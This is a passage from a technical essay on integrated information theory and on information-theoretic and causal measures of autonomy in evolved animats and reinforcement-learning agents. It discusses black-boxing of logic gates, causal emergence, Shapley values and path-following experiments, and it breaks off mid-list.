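where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One can estimate it from recordings, which is a great advantage for organisms whose parts nobody can set at will. But like other statistics from recordings, it partly reflects the environment. Nor does the measure test whether the set is one thing. Two unconnected nodes that each hold a random bit carry one bit apiece, so the pair carries two bits and scores higher than either node, whereas its Φ is zero.

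*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two identical objects have the same content, so no information-theoretic property of that content can tell them apart. It proposes testing whether two individuals are separate by using the information they share under interventions. The test has an adjustable parameter, and a separation counts as stronger if it persists over a wider range of values, which makes individuality a matter of degree. The paper applies the test to patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells with no built-in boundaries.

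For living systems, biologists in an older tradition associated with Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela draw the border by self-production instead. A cell makes and replaces its own components, including the membrane that encloses it. By that standard no animat, recurrent or not, has a border of its own, because animats don't produce their own nodes. Albantakis therefore leaves self-production and metabolism out of her 2021 study.

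"Self-maintained" in the two-part definition can therefore have a weaker or a stronger meaning. Marshall and colleagues apply it to a border that stays in place while the states of the nodes change, even though their model fixes the nodes and connections from the start. A recurrent animat could meet this weaker condition but not the stronger one, which a cell meets by continually rebuilding itself.

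## Causes at the level of neurons and at the level of logic gates

Calculations of Φ and of causal strength both start from a list of nodes. But a node with a complicated logic table could itself be a circuit of simple gates, and one can look for the causes of an action among the gates instead. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis and colleagues analysed one evolved animat both ways. The animat distinguishes blocks it should catch from blocks it should avoid with 97.7 per cent accuracy. They described its network as seven nodes (two sensors, three hidden nodes and two motors) and as 72 logic gates that do the same job. They found different causes for the same movement in the two descriptions, which bears on whether only the smallest parts of a system cause anything.

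### Treating a group of gates as one node

A signal takes several updates to pass through several gates, so in this circuit four updates of the gates make one update of the nodes. Each node corresponds to a group of gates with one output gate, and the node's state is the state of that output gate after the four updates. The other gates in the group affect the node's state only through the output gate.

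*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) sets out the rules for grouping logic gates into black boxes. No gate may belong to two groups, and every gate in a group must contribute to the group's output. To find out what a group does, one sets its inputs to every possible combination, lets the gates inside run undisturbed for the whole longer time step, and then reads the output gate. The internal gates start in random states so that their initial states do not count as an influence of one node on another. Connections that leave the group from any gate other than the output gate are also replaced with noise.

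The older alternative is coarse-graining, which bases a group's state on the average of its members' states. Averaging makes sense for similar neurons, but in a circuit whose gates have different functions, it would lose the differences that make the circuit work.

### The same movement at two levels

The 43 gates that make up the animat's hidden part have a Φ of 0.032. The three hidden nodes have a Φ of 0.213, more than six times as much.

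The causes of a move to the left also differ between the two levels. At the gate level, each motor's output gate has its own cause, one with a strength of 2.0 bits and the other with 0.415 bits. The two output gates together have no further cause, whereas at the node level the joint state of the two motors has its own cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits.

Copying delays are enough to produce this kind of difference. Suppose two hidden nodes, A and B, feed two motors, an OR gate and an AND gate, and each motor receives the signals through its own pair of copying gates. A is on and B is off, so OR comes on and AND stays off. If we look one update back, each motor depends only on its own copying gates, so the motors' joint state has no cause of its own. If we look two updates back, both motors depend on A and B, as in the OR and AND pair with shared inputs, and their joint state has a cause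 with a strength of 0.17 bits.

Φ can rise for a similar reason. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues connected three XOR gates through six copying gates, so that each XOR gate responded to the other two after a delay. The nine gates had a Φ of 0.25. Grouping each XOR gate with its two copying gates into one node, and measuring over two updates, raised Φ to 1.875. Both descriptions have three mechanisms of equal strength. At the gate level, each mechanism is a single XOR gate that constrains only the copying gates next to it, so a cut can damage one mechanism and leave the other two intact. At the node level, each mechanism is a pair of XOR gates that, together with its constraints, involves the whole system, so any cut damages all three mechanisms.

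Φ does not always increase with group size. In a circuit of 55 gates from the same study, Φ was 0.453 for the individual gates, 0.080 when the gates formed 20 groups, and 2.333 when they formed five. The vast majority of groupings had a Φ of zero. In many of these, there was no single time step over which all the groups affected one another.

### The argument against causal reductionism

Causal reductionism is the view that once we know what caused each elementary part of a system to do what it did, no causes remain to be found. Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, credit the classic argument for excluding further causes to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Applied to the animat, the argument is that the gates' states at one step are enough to produce the gates' states at the next. The gates' states also settle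 the nodes' states, since a node is on exactly when its output gate is on. (Philosophers call this dependence supervenience.) By this argument, once the gates have produced their next states, the nodes' next states are settled too, and nothing is left for a node to cause.

Grasso and colleagues reply that this treats causation as prediction, even though one can predict everything a system does without finding all the causes. Their example is a simulated frog that eats two kinds of small bug, left-bugs and right-bugs, and must escape from super-bugs, each made of a left-bug and a right-bug joined together.

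In one species of frog, a separate neuron detects each kind of bug. A second species has only a left-bug neuron and a right-bug neuron. A super-bug makes both fire, and the frog jumps over it. Both species detect and avoid super-bugs, but when causes are identified one neuron at a time, the super-bug is the cause of a neuron's firing only in the first species. In a third species, each frog has just one of the two neurons. If a frog with the left-bug neuron and a frog with the right-bug neuron happen to sit side by side in front of a super-bug, the same two neurons fire and both frogs escape by luck. The joint firing of the two neurons has an α of zero in this case, but an α above zero in the second species, where its cause is the super-bug's sensor pattern.

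For the animat's move to the left, one can set out the argument as follows:

1. An event has a cause of its own if it constrains the past in a way that its parts do not when separated (α > 0).
2. The joint state of the two motors is an event, and so it may have a cause.
3. At the gate level, this joint state has no cause of its own.
4. At the node level, it has one, with a strength of 0.35 bits.
5. Therefore the gate-level account, although it predicts every movement, leaves out a cause.

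The argument is valid if "the gate-level account" means the account of single gate updates, but its conclusion is then weaker than it looks. The first result covers one gate update and the second covers four. A reductionist could also calculate causes among the gates over four updates. Each node's state is the state of its output gate, so the node-level cause of the move is a set of gate states four updates earlier. If every signal takes exactly four updates to get from one output gate to the next, this calculation should give the same 0.35 bits without any mention of nodes.

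The reductionist's defence implies that the causes over a long interval are more than the links over short intervals put together, so it is unavailable to anyone who believes that all causation happens from one smallest time step to the next. A reductionist who believes only that gates do all the causing can still accept the 0.35 bits.

### Whether the joint state needs a cause

The premise that joint states have causes is also open to dispute. Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, argues that Grasso and colleagues attack a position reductionists do not hold. A reductionist starts from the basic parts and their actual interactions, and need not assume that each part acts alone or that their influences simply add up. This account already includes the two neurons and their interactions with each other and everything else, so calling the pair a second-order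 mechanism adds a description but no further cause.

This reply works well for the frogs. In the second species, the two neurons share a middle sensor, whereas each of the lucky frogs has its own sensors. Any list of parts and connections would include this difference, so a reductionist can tell the two cases apart without appealing to a joint cause.

Whether neurons with shared inputs have a joint cause also depends on their logic functions, even when the wiring and activity are the same. In an example adapted from Grasso and colleagues, neuron C receives input from A and B, neuron D copies B, and all four are on. If C is an AND gate, its being on guarantees that A and B were both on, so C and D together add nothing and the pair has no cause of its own. If C is an XNOR gate, its being on leaves open whether A and B were both on or both off. D's being on rules out the second possibility,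 so the pair has a cause of its own with 1 bit.

The analysis therefore finds a difference that a wiring diagram does not show. A reductionist can correctly reply that the difference still follows from the logic tables of C and D, since the calculation uses nothing else. The remaining disagreement is over whether "C and D were on" needs explaining in addition to "C was on" and "D was on". The animat's move depends on both motors, but one can explain a move to the left by explaining why one motor was on and why the other was off, then adding the rule that this combination moves the animat left.

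Sánchez-Cañizares is not a reductionist. He thinks IIT measures integration without explaining what brings it about, and he looks for the explanation in the Aristotelian idea of form, which makes a collection of parts one thing. His objection to the frogs does not depend on that idea.

### Groups built by hand

Albantakis and colleagues built the animat's groups of gates by hand to reproduce nodes that had already evolved. When they traced the causes of an action back gate by gate instead of node by node, causal strength peaked at the nodes' output gates. The hand-built design matters most for this result, which might suggest that an investigator who knew nothing of the nodes could rediscover them from the chain of causes.

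But each group has only one output gate, and everything passing from one node to another has to go through it. A concentration of causal strength at these gates is therefore partly a result of the circuit's design. Evolving a circuit gate by gate, with no nodes specified in advance, would be a better test. Such a circuit might have no gates that everything has to pass through, which would make it unclear where one node ended and the next began.

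The gate-level figures also apply to only one of many possible circuits. Engineers can build the same logic table from different gates with different delays, and the resulting circuits could differ in Φ and in the causes of single updates even if the animat behaved identically.

### Causal emergence and its critics

The animat study belongs to a line of work on causal emergence, the claim that a system can have more causal power at a coarser level of description than at a finer one. An earlier version of the claim used effective information, which measures how much a system's present state determines its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each possible state equally often. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) extended the claim to integrated information.

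For example, suppose a system has four states. State 4 always leads to itself, while each of the other three leads to state 1, 2 or 3 at random. The effective information is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If we group states 1 to 3 as "off" and call state 4 "on", then off always leads to off and on always leads to on. Setting each equally often therefore gives 1 bit, which is more than the finer description gives.

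All of this gain comes from changing the weights. Setting "on" and "off" equally often puts the system in state 4 half the time instead of a quarter. With the original weights, the grouped system also has 0.81 bits. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the objection that there is no empirical basis for preferring equal weights to any others. It also cites Dewhurst's argument that the theory describes better causal explanations rather than new causal powers.

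Another criticism, made in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), is that the original theory picks the grouping with the highest effective information without considering how badly that grouping may distort the finer dynamics. Later work also requires the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy.

Supporters have replied by moving away from the original measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) argues that the effect appears under many measures, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) revises the theory's reliance on effective information. Agreement between measures is a good answer to the suspicion that one formula produces the whole effect, but it doesn't address Dewhurst's objection, since he could accept every number and still regard the coarse level as merely a useful description.

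The objection about weights does not apply to the animat in the same way. Setting a node on or off equally often sets its output gate on or off equally often, so black-boxing leaves those weights unchanged. The objection does apply to an example that Grasso and colleagues use to extend their argument to larger units. They combine two binary inputs into one unit whose state is the number of inputs that are on. The causal strength rises from 0.46 to 0.56 bits, but when the states are weighted equally, "both on" is now one state in three instead of one in four. In the same network, they find a cause with 0.28 bits over two small time steps and none over one. That result resembles the animat's joint cause, and it depends on the length of the interval.

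### Choosing one level

IIT does not allow causes at both levels, even if each account is said to answer a different question. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch apply the exclusion principle to levels of description: a mechanism cannot have effects at a fine grain and additional effects at a coarser one, because that would count the same difference twice. If the coarser grain is more irreducible, it excludes the finer one. Kim's argument also assumes that there cannot be causes at two levels, but it always excludes the higher level, while in IIT the excluded level depends on a calculation of irreducibility. Sánchez-Cañizares questions the shared assumption and asks why causes at several levels could not work together.

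By IIT's standard, one grouping with a higher Φ shows that the 43 individual gates are not the right description of the animat's hidden part. Showing that the three nodes are the right one would require comparing them with every alternative, including smaller sets of gates and groups with different boundaries. Albantakis and colleagues did not search all the groupings, and there are too many for anyone to do so by brute force. The eight-node yeast cell-cycle network that Marshall and colleagues analysed in 2018 has 4,140 possible groupings, with about ten ways on average to choose the output nodes for each. A network of 20 elements has about 52 trillion groupings.

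A later change to the theory creates a more serious difficulty. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) requires each larger unit to be integrated in its own right, and more so than any smaller system within it. Otherwise one could build a unified system out of parts that barely interact. In one example, two elements influence each other so weakly that the pair has an integrated information of 0.005, less than one of them has alone. The pair therefore does not qualify as a unit, though it would if the connections were strong enough. The 2018 method tested only the system as a whole, by cutting between its smallest elements even where this cut through a larger unit.

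Most of the animat's groups of gates are feed-forward, so they have no integrated information. Under the 2026 rules, those groups could not be units of a complex, no matter how high the Φ of the nodes is. The same is true of the XOR gates with copying delays, the simplest example of a gain from black-boxing. The 2026 rules also allow a larger unit only two states, so the three-state unit in Grasso and colleagues' example would not qualify, although an experimenter may still use it as a description.

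The value of 0.35 bits does not change, because the formula for α does not depend on whether a node is a unit. But many of the same researchers hold the principle stated in the title of *Only what exists can cause*, and in IIT a larger unit exists in its own right only if it passes such tests. Grasso and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving open whether their frogs contain any such units. For the animat, one would have to find other units that pass. The 2026 framework permits this in principle, since gates outside a unit can carry signals between units as background. A new calculation would be needed to find out whether the 72-gate circuit contains any such units, and whether they match the evolved nodes.

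## What the causal account adds to Φ and to other measures of autonomy

Researchers had proposed several measures of autonomy before anyone calculated the causes of an animat's actions. Many need only a recording of what a system did, so they can be used on far larger systems than the causal account, which requires a search through every set of nodes. If one of these measures, or Φ, gave the same results as the causal account, there would be little reason to do the search. In her 2021 study of path-following animats, Albantakis computed a wide range of these measures for the same networks. She grouped them under three aspects of autonomy: how far a system determines its own states, whether it forms an entity separate from its environment, and whether its actions come from its internal mechanisms.

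### What the environment leaves undetermined

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed to measure autonomy by what the environment's history cannot explain. Let $V_t$ be the state of the system at step $t$ and $E_t$ the state of its environment. Then

$$A_m = H(V_t \mid E_{t-1},\dots,E_{t-m}) - H(V_t \mid V_{t-1}, E_{t-1},\dots,E_{t-m}),$$

where $H$ is again entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's state that remains when one knows the last $m$ states of the environment. The second is what remains when one also knows the system's own previous state. $A_m$ is therefore the information that the system's past gives about its present, over and above the recent past of its surroundings.

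For animats, Albantakis uses the sensor readings in place of the environment and treats the hidden nodes and motors as the system. In a deterministic animat the second term is zero, so $A_m$ is the uncertainty that remains given the last $m$ readings.

The value of $A_m$ can depend heavily on $m$, even for the same animat. In the latch example, a hidden node A turns on when the sensor does and then keeps itself on. If the sensor is on at step 0 in half of all trials and off at every later step, A is on at step 10 in half the trials. The readings from steps 1 to 9 are the same in every trial and give no information about A, so $A_9$ is 1 bit. Including the reading from step 0 fully determines A's state, so $A_{10}$ is zero.

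The same thing happens in any deterministic animat that starts each trial in the same state. Its complete sensor history fixes every later state of the network, so $A_m$ falls to zero once $m$ covers the whole trial. For smaller values of $m$, $A_m$ measures how much the animat retains from readings more than $m$ steps old. Bertschinger (2009) also found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems, in a research report also titled *Autonomy*.

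Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether as a contributor to autonomy, though she accepts that one may discount it when studying particular aspects of autonomous behaviour. Once A is on, no later sensor reading can switch it off, so at step 10 the animat is independent of its present surroundings in a way that a reflex is not. Her view is disputable, because whoever controlled the sensor at step 0 also decided what A would be at step 10.

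With a long enough history, $A_m$ discounts stored observations altogether but still counts stored random values towards autonomy, which is strange. Suppose that physical noise sets A to a random value at the start of each trial, and A then holds that value. No sensor reading ever reveals it, so $A_m$ stays at 1 bit however large $m$ is. Albantakis notes more generally that for large $m$ the measure may capture only random noise in the system's units. It seems better to regard $m$ as a choice of how long an animat must have held information before we treat it as the animat's own. Backtracking involves a similar choice, since it stops after 15 steps.

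The direct causes of an action need no such cut-off. They include a stored bit only if it helped to cause the motor's state. In the earlier network where the motor M is an AND gate fed by the latch A and the sensor S, the direct hidden ratio is 50 per cent whenever M comes on. If A is on but S is off, M stays off and the only cause is S being off, so the ratio is zero. $A_m$, in contrast, includes the stored bit whether or not the motor uses it.

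### Recordings that fit two explanations

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, gave a similar idea a form that is easier to estimate from data. Granger causality comes from econometrics: one series "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. To find a variable's G-autonomy, one predicts it twice by linear regression, first from the past of the external variables alone and then from that past together with the variable's own. If the two predictions have errors $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$,

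$$\text{G-autonomy} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon')}.$$

If including a variable's own past halves the variance of the prediction error, the variable's G-autonomy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Seth found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a simulation of predation.

G-autonomy and $A_m$ are closely related when the variables are Gaussian. Granger causality between such variables is exactly twice the corresponding difference in entropies (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010, *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*), and by the same algebra G-autonomy is twice a quantity of the same form as $A_m$. For binary nodes, the two measures can differ completely. Suppose that a node's next state is the XOR of its present state and a random sensor reading. Neither input is correlated with the next state, so a linear regression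 can't use them to predict it, and G-autonomy is zero. But given the reading, the node's present state determines its next one, so $A_1$ is 1 bit.

Bertschinger and colleagues regard such cases as a problem for their own measure too, because one cannot attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. In the causal account, the node and the sensor are a joint cause with a strength of 1 bit, split equally between them by convention. This shows that the outcome needed both, but not which of them was in control.

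Barrett and colleagues point out another way G-autonomy can fail. If a second variable duplicates an autonomous one, the duplicate's past predicts the original as well as the original's own past does, so the original no longer appears autonomous. Their remedy is to analyse the two as a group, which requires finding the right group first. Duplicates are less of a problem for the causal account. If a motor copies hidden node A, and hidden node B always happens to match A, the cause is still A, because setting B by hand does not affect the motor.

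Informational closure is a different property, and concerns whether anything from outside still affects the system. One measures the information that flows in from the environment as

$$J = H(V_{t+1} \mid V_t) - H(V_{t+1} \mid V_t, E_t).$$

If $J$ is zero, knowing the environment's state does not improve a prediction from the system's own state, and the system is informationally closed. A system that receives no input is trivially closed, but a system can also be closed because its states already reflect the regularities of its surroundings, so that what happens next outside adds nothing new. *Non-trivial informational closure* measures this as the information between successive states of the system minus $A_m$. A positive value suggests that the system models its environment. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, studied the measure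 in a process of statistical learning. They cite the original suggestion that it could capture modelling regardless of a system's internal structure or whether it contains explicit representations.

Indifference to structure is useful if one wants to compare a brain with a program. It is a handicap if one wants to know what caused what. Imagine a lamp and an animat with a sensor S and a hidden node A. Lamp and node are both on throughout half the trials and both off throughout the other half. In one version, A keeps its own state and the lamp copies A. In the other, the lamp keeps its own state and A copies the lamp by way of S. The recordings are identical, so every measure computed from recordings is identical too:

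| Quantity | A keeps its state, lamp copies A | Lamp keeps its state, A copies lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Information between successive states of A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $A_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Flow from the environment, $J$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-trivial informational closure | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Actual cause of A being on | A | S |

Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this ambiguity. If the environment drives the system, they recommend $A_m$, which is correctly zero in the second version. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the information between successive states, which is 1 bit in the first. Choosing the measure therefore requires knowing whether the system drives the environment or the reverse. Neither recommendation quite fits an animat, because it and its block world affect each other. Every move changes what the sensors will detect.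 To resolve the ambiguity, they defined a causal version of their measure for systems whose interactions are known.

Effective information, which came up earlier in connection with larger units, also replaces observation with intervention. For a network with $N$ possible states $v$, the formula is

$$EI = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{v} D_{KL}\big(p(V_t \mid do(v)) \,\|\, \bar p(V_t)\big).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average distribution over all $N$ settings, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. In a deterministic network, the effective information equals the entropy of $\bar p$. For the two-node network of OR and AND, the next state is 10 after half of the settings, 00 after a quarter and 11 after a quarter, so the effective information is 1.5 bits. If the network stays in state 10 throughout a recording, the information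 between its successive recorded states is zero, because nothing varies.

Intervening is not enough by itself, though. Effective information for the animat's whole network, including the sensor, is 1 bit in both versions of the lamp example, because the network's present state completely determines the next state of A. The total is the same whether this happens through A or through S. Only the causal account identifies which nodes the constraint came from.

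### Dividing a cause with Shapley values

To get one number per animat, Albantakis also had to divide the causal strength α of each cause between sensors and hidden nodes. The 2019 experiment had given every node in a cause an equal share, but she used Shapley values instead. A node's Shapley value is the average rise in α when that node is added, taken over every possible order of adding the nodes one at a time.

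Suppose a motor comes on when hidden node A is on and sensors S1 and S2 match. All three are on, and the motor comes on. Of the eight possible input states, only two turn it on (A on with both sensors on, and A on with both sensors off), which gives these strengths:

| Nodes included | α in bits |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| S1 alone, or S2 alone | 0 |
| A and one sensor | 1 |
| S1 and S2 | 1 |
| A, S1 and S2 | 2 |

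The actual cause is all three nodes, with a strength of 2 bits. The hidden node, A, adds 1 bit whenever it is added, so its Shapley value is 1. A sensor adds 1 bit only if the other sensor has already been added, which is the case in half of the orders, so each sensor's value is 0.5. The hidden ratio is 50 per cent. Equal division would have given 33 per cent, because one of the three nodes is hidden. Dividing the strength in proportion to what each node contributes alone would have given 100 per cent, as if the sensors were irrelevant.

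The method can also give counterintuitive results. Suppose a motor turns on if and only if exactly one of its three inputs is on, and hidden node C is on while both sensors are off. The motor would have stayed off without C. But taken alone, C being on makes the motor less likely to turn on, so its strength by itself is −0.585 bits. If this negative value enters the Shapley average unchanged, C gets 0.14 of the 1.415 bits, or 10 per cent, and each sensor gets 45 per cent. An equal division would give C a third. Shapley values measure how much adding each node's state to the others narrows down the past, not how much the action depended on that node.

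Albantakis applied the calculation to the direct causes of every set of motor states, without tracing the causes further back. She then averaged the results over the state transitions that each animat went through, weighted by how often they occurred. In the 2019 experiment, every distinct transition counted once. The causal strengths describe only the network, but the weighting makes the average depend on what the animat encounters. In the example of the motor that needs both the latch and the sensor, the average hidden ratio with the latch on is 25 per cent if the sensor is on half the time and 5 per cent if it is on a tenth of the time.

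### A path to follow, with and without memory

The animats in the 2021 study had to follow a winding path to a goal. At each bend, a symbol on the path indicated whether to turn left or right by 45 degrees. An animat could stand still, turn left, turn right, move forward or reverse. It gained fitness for every path location it visited and for any time left when it reached the goal. It lost a quarter of a point for every step off the path. Three sensors registered whether it was on the path, off the path or at a bend, and one or two others detected the symbol.

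The three conditions differed in what the symbols meant. For each condition, Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions and took one animat from the last generation of each run.

| Condition | Meaning of the turn symbols | Generations | Animats that completed every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed symbols | 0 is always left and 1 always right | 50,000 | 50 of 50 |
| Two random symbols | Assigned afresh for each trial | 150,000 | 31 of 50 |
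| Four random symbols | Assigned afresh for each trial | 150,000 | 16 of 50 |

Evolution can build the right response into the network if the symbols have fixed meanings, but if the meanings are random, the animat has to learn during the trial which symbol means which direction and remember it. This associative memory takes one bit for two symbols.

The comparison covers only the 97 animats that completed every path, so they perform equally well but differ in how they work. All 97 also completed two further paths that were not used in their evolution. Out of a maximum of four connected hidden nodes, animats in the fixed condition averaged 1.9 and those in each random condition averaged 3.4.

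The animats did not strictly need associative memory to complete the paths. Albantakis notes that other strategies can work but take extra steps. Of the 16 successful animats with four random symbols, none used both of the sensors that read the symbol, and two used neither. The condition was therefore a weaker test of a larger memory than intended. The random conditions also ran for three times as many generations as the fixed one, which could account for some of the growth in the networks.

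### Which measures followed the task

Albantakis calculated $A_m$ using the last four sensor readings ($m = 4$). The value calculated from recorded activity was close to zero bits in the fixed condition and about 1 bit in both random conditions. It hardly varied between animats within each condition, although their wiring differed greatly.

With two random symbols, the bit is probably the remembered association. The animat learned it more than four steps ago, so recent readings do not reveal it, and every animat that relies on the association has to store it. Albantakis expects that the value might fall to zero with a longer history, as it does for the latch. With four symbols, the bit cannot always be a remembered association, because two of the animats never read a symbol. They still had to keep track of something from earlier in the trial.

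Recorded $A_m$ was nearly useless for distinguishing between successful animats. Its lack of variation partly reflects the decision to study only those animats. If success requires one stored bit, they all have one. Among all 150 animats, recorded $A_m$ might well have separated those that had evolved a memory from those that had not.

The interventional version of $A_4$, which gives all possible states equal weight, was also higher in the random conditions but varied widely within each. Two animats can behave alike on the paths and have different logic tables for situations that the paths never produce. Across all 97 animats, the two versions had a correlation of 0.70. Since the recorded version barely varied within a condition, most of that correlation must come from the difference between the fixed condition and the others. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that one version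 can replace the other when comparing animats that evolved for the same task.

| Measure | Data used | Between conditions | Among animats that solved the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ | Recorded activity | About 0 bits with fixed symbols, about 1 bit with random ones | Hardly varied |
| Interventional $A_4$ | Interventions | Higher with random symbols | Varied widely |
| Information between successive states | Recorded activity | Differed between all three | Highest values in recurrent networks |
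| Informational closure, both measures | Recorded activity | Small differences | No clear correlation with Φ |
| Φ | Interventions | Highest on average with two random symbols | Zero in feed-forward networks |
| Hidden ratio of direct causes | Interventions, averaged over recorded transitions | Little difference | Varied widely |

Several of the measures were nearly the same in practice. Effective information correlated at 0.93 with the interventional $A_4$, and the information between successive recorded states correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of those states. In a deterministic network, each state always leads to the same next state, so the information between successive states mainly reflects how many different states the animat passes through. Networks with noisy nodes would better separate variety from self-determination, but the study included none.

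The information that sensors carry about the motors one step later was lowest in the condition with two random symbols, as one would expect if memory plays a larger part in guiding the animat there. A measure of how closely behaviour follows the senses can therefore fall as the task becomes more demanding.

Albantakis also estimated the complexity of the animats' activity by counting the distinct patterns in a string of their states, a method related to file compression. The animats with two random symbols had the lowest complexity in recorded activity, but the highest when she set the networks to every possible state and held the sensors constant. She concludes that the environment accounts for almost all of the complex activity in the fixed condition, whereas animats in the random conditions could produce more complex activity than their task required.

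The hidden ratio varied a great deal within every condition and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Albantakis takes the variation as a sign that the animats solved the same task with many different strategies. Some steered mostly by their sensors and others mostly by hidden nodes. The ratio is therefore a poor indicator of how much memory a task requires. The higher ratio of the one-sensor animats in 2019 may partly reflect which nodes were available as causes.

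### Integrated networks whose actions come from the sensors

Φ can be high when the hidden ratio is low, and low when the hidden ratio is high, as a few changes to one small network show. In the starting network, two hidden nodes, A and B, copy each other, and a motor, M, copies A.

| Network | Φ of the hidden nodes | Direct hidden ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other, M copies A | Above zero | 100% |
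| A and B copy each other, M copies the sensor | Above zero | 0% |
| A copies the sensor, M copies A | Zero | 100% |

Moving the motor's input from A to the sensor doesn't change the hidden nodes, so their Φ stays the same, but none of the motor's states has an internal cause any more. Breaking the loop between A and B reduces Φ to zero, but the motor still takes its state from A, so its states still have an internal cause.

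One might suspect that evolution would never produce such lopsided designs, since an integrated core that does nothing for behaviour gives no advantage. Albantakis picked out three of the successful animats to compare:

| Animat's condition | Hidden ratio | Interventional $A_4$ | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random symbols | High | High | High |
| Fixed symbols | High | Low | Zero |
| Fixed symbols | Low | Intermediate | Intermediate |

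The two animats from the fixed condition completed the same paths with the same symbols. In the animat with a Φ of zero, hidden nodes accounted for much of what the motors did. In the other, the hidden nodes constrained each other, but the sensors mostly determined the motors' states. Ranking the two by Φ therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how much their hidden nodes contributed to their actions.

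These results suggest that Φ does not capture everything in the causal account. Φ measures how far the hidden nodes form a unit whose parts constrain each other. It has one value for the network in a given state, regardless of which motor is being considered, and disconnecting the motors would not change it. The causal account starts from a particular motor state and traces it to the nodes that caused it. It can therefore give different causes for two identical movements, such as the moves to the right at steps 15 and 32 in the block-catching trial. Averaging the hidden ratio over a whole life loses much of this detail, because an animat whose actions are half reflexes and half internally caused can have the same average as one whose actions all have mixed causes.

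The causal account is equally incomplete on its own. If two unconnected hidden nodes each drive one motor, both motor states have entirely internal causes, but the hidden ratio does not show that the animat's interior consists of two separate parts. Albantakis points out that measures of informational closure may not show this either.

The lack of correlation between Φ and the hidden ratio is weaker evidence than the examples. Many of the 97 animats had a Φ of zero by definition, including most of those in the fixed condition, and so many identical values make a correlation hard to detect. With at most four hidden nodes, the remaining values could span only a narrow range. In larger networks, or in tasks where an animat has to combine several memories before it acts, integration and internal causes might occur together more often.

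The values of Φ also depend on the version of the theory. Albantakis used IIT 3.0, with Φ set to zero for feed-forward networks, but all 97 animats had at least one hidden node that fed into itself. The 2026 rules for larger units allow a single element to have integrated information, so a later version could give some of the "zero" animats a positive value, and the refinement that penalises certainty could lower the values of others towards zero. The contrast between her two fixed-symbol animats would need to be recalculated. The result for the small networks is less dependent on the version, because rewiring the motor alone changes the causes of the motor's states but cannot affect the Φ of the hidden nodes under any version that leaves motors outside the system.

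### Agents too large for the full analysis

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, applied the recorded measures to agents that learn during their own lifetime, by trial and error for a reward. They used $A_m$ with only the latest state of the environment, and split the information about the agent's next state into parts. Unique information, $U$, is available only from the agent's present state. Shared information, $R$, is available from either the agent or the environment. Synergistic information, $C$, becomes available only when one knows both, as with an XOR gate. In these terms,

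$$A_1 = U + C, \qquad I(V_t; V_{t+1}) = U + R,$$

and non-trivial informational closure is the difference, $R - C$. The split makes it possible to leave out synergy, which Bertschinger and colleagues had found hard to attribute. Ingel and colleagues suspect that $U$ alone may be the better measure of autonomy when the environment drives the agent, but leave the question open. Several definitions of the parts are in use, and they obtained similar results with two of them.

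In one of their tasks, an agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols. Some repetitions were visible and others hidden, so the agent could copy what it saw or rely on memory. Its memory was a recurrent network of 32 units. They varied the probability that a repetition was hidden from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained 30 agents at each value. As hidden repetitions became more common, $A_1$ fell, but the total information about the agent's next state fell faster, so $A_1$ made up a growing fraction of it.

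They then tested whether the measure could predict behaviour. They gave each visible symbol a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a wrong one, which should disrupt an agent that copies but not one that remembers. Agents with more unique information in the original task tended to do better with wrong symbols, especially if they had trained with many hidden repetitions. This is evidence that a recorded measure can detect reliance on memory in a network far too large for an exhaustive causal search, although it does not identify what caused any single output. Even if each of the 32 units had only two states, such a search would have to cover about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of occurrence and candidate cause.

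In their other task, the autonomy measures fell during training, which is a more awkward result. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares to collect food that appeared in the corners, and Ingel and colleagues defined its internal state as the corners it was heading for. In the version where food rarely disappeared before the agent reached it, the best policy was always to go after the food. Once the agent learned this, its unique information fell to zero, because the position of the food completely determined where it was heading. They suggest that the measures fell because good policies are more restrictive than poor ones, which would mean that an agent can lose autonomy, as these measures define it, just by becoming good at its task.

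*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) calls for measuring the autonomy of systems from their behaviour in actual use, because existing methods apply during design or testing. Such a measure could cover machines whose internal workings are secret or too complicated to analyse. If it used behaviour alone, it would give the same score to any two animats that made the same movements in the same situations, even if a hidden node caused one's movements and a sensor caused the other's.

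## Whether internally caused actions make an artificial system an agent

If hidden nodes caused an animat's movement, it is tempting to conclude that the animat acted as an agent. The inference has four steps:

1. Hidden nodes were part of the cause of the movement.
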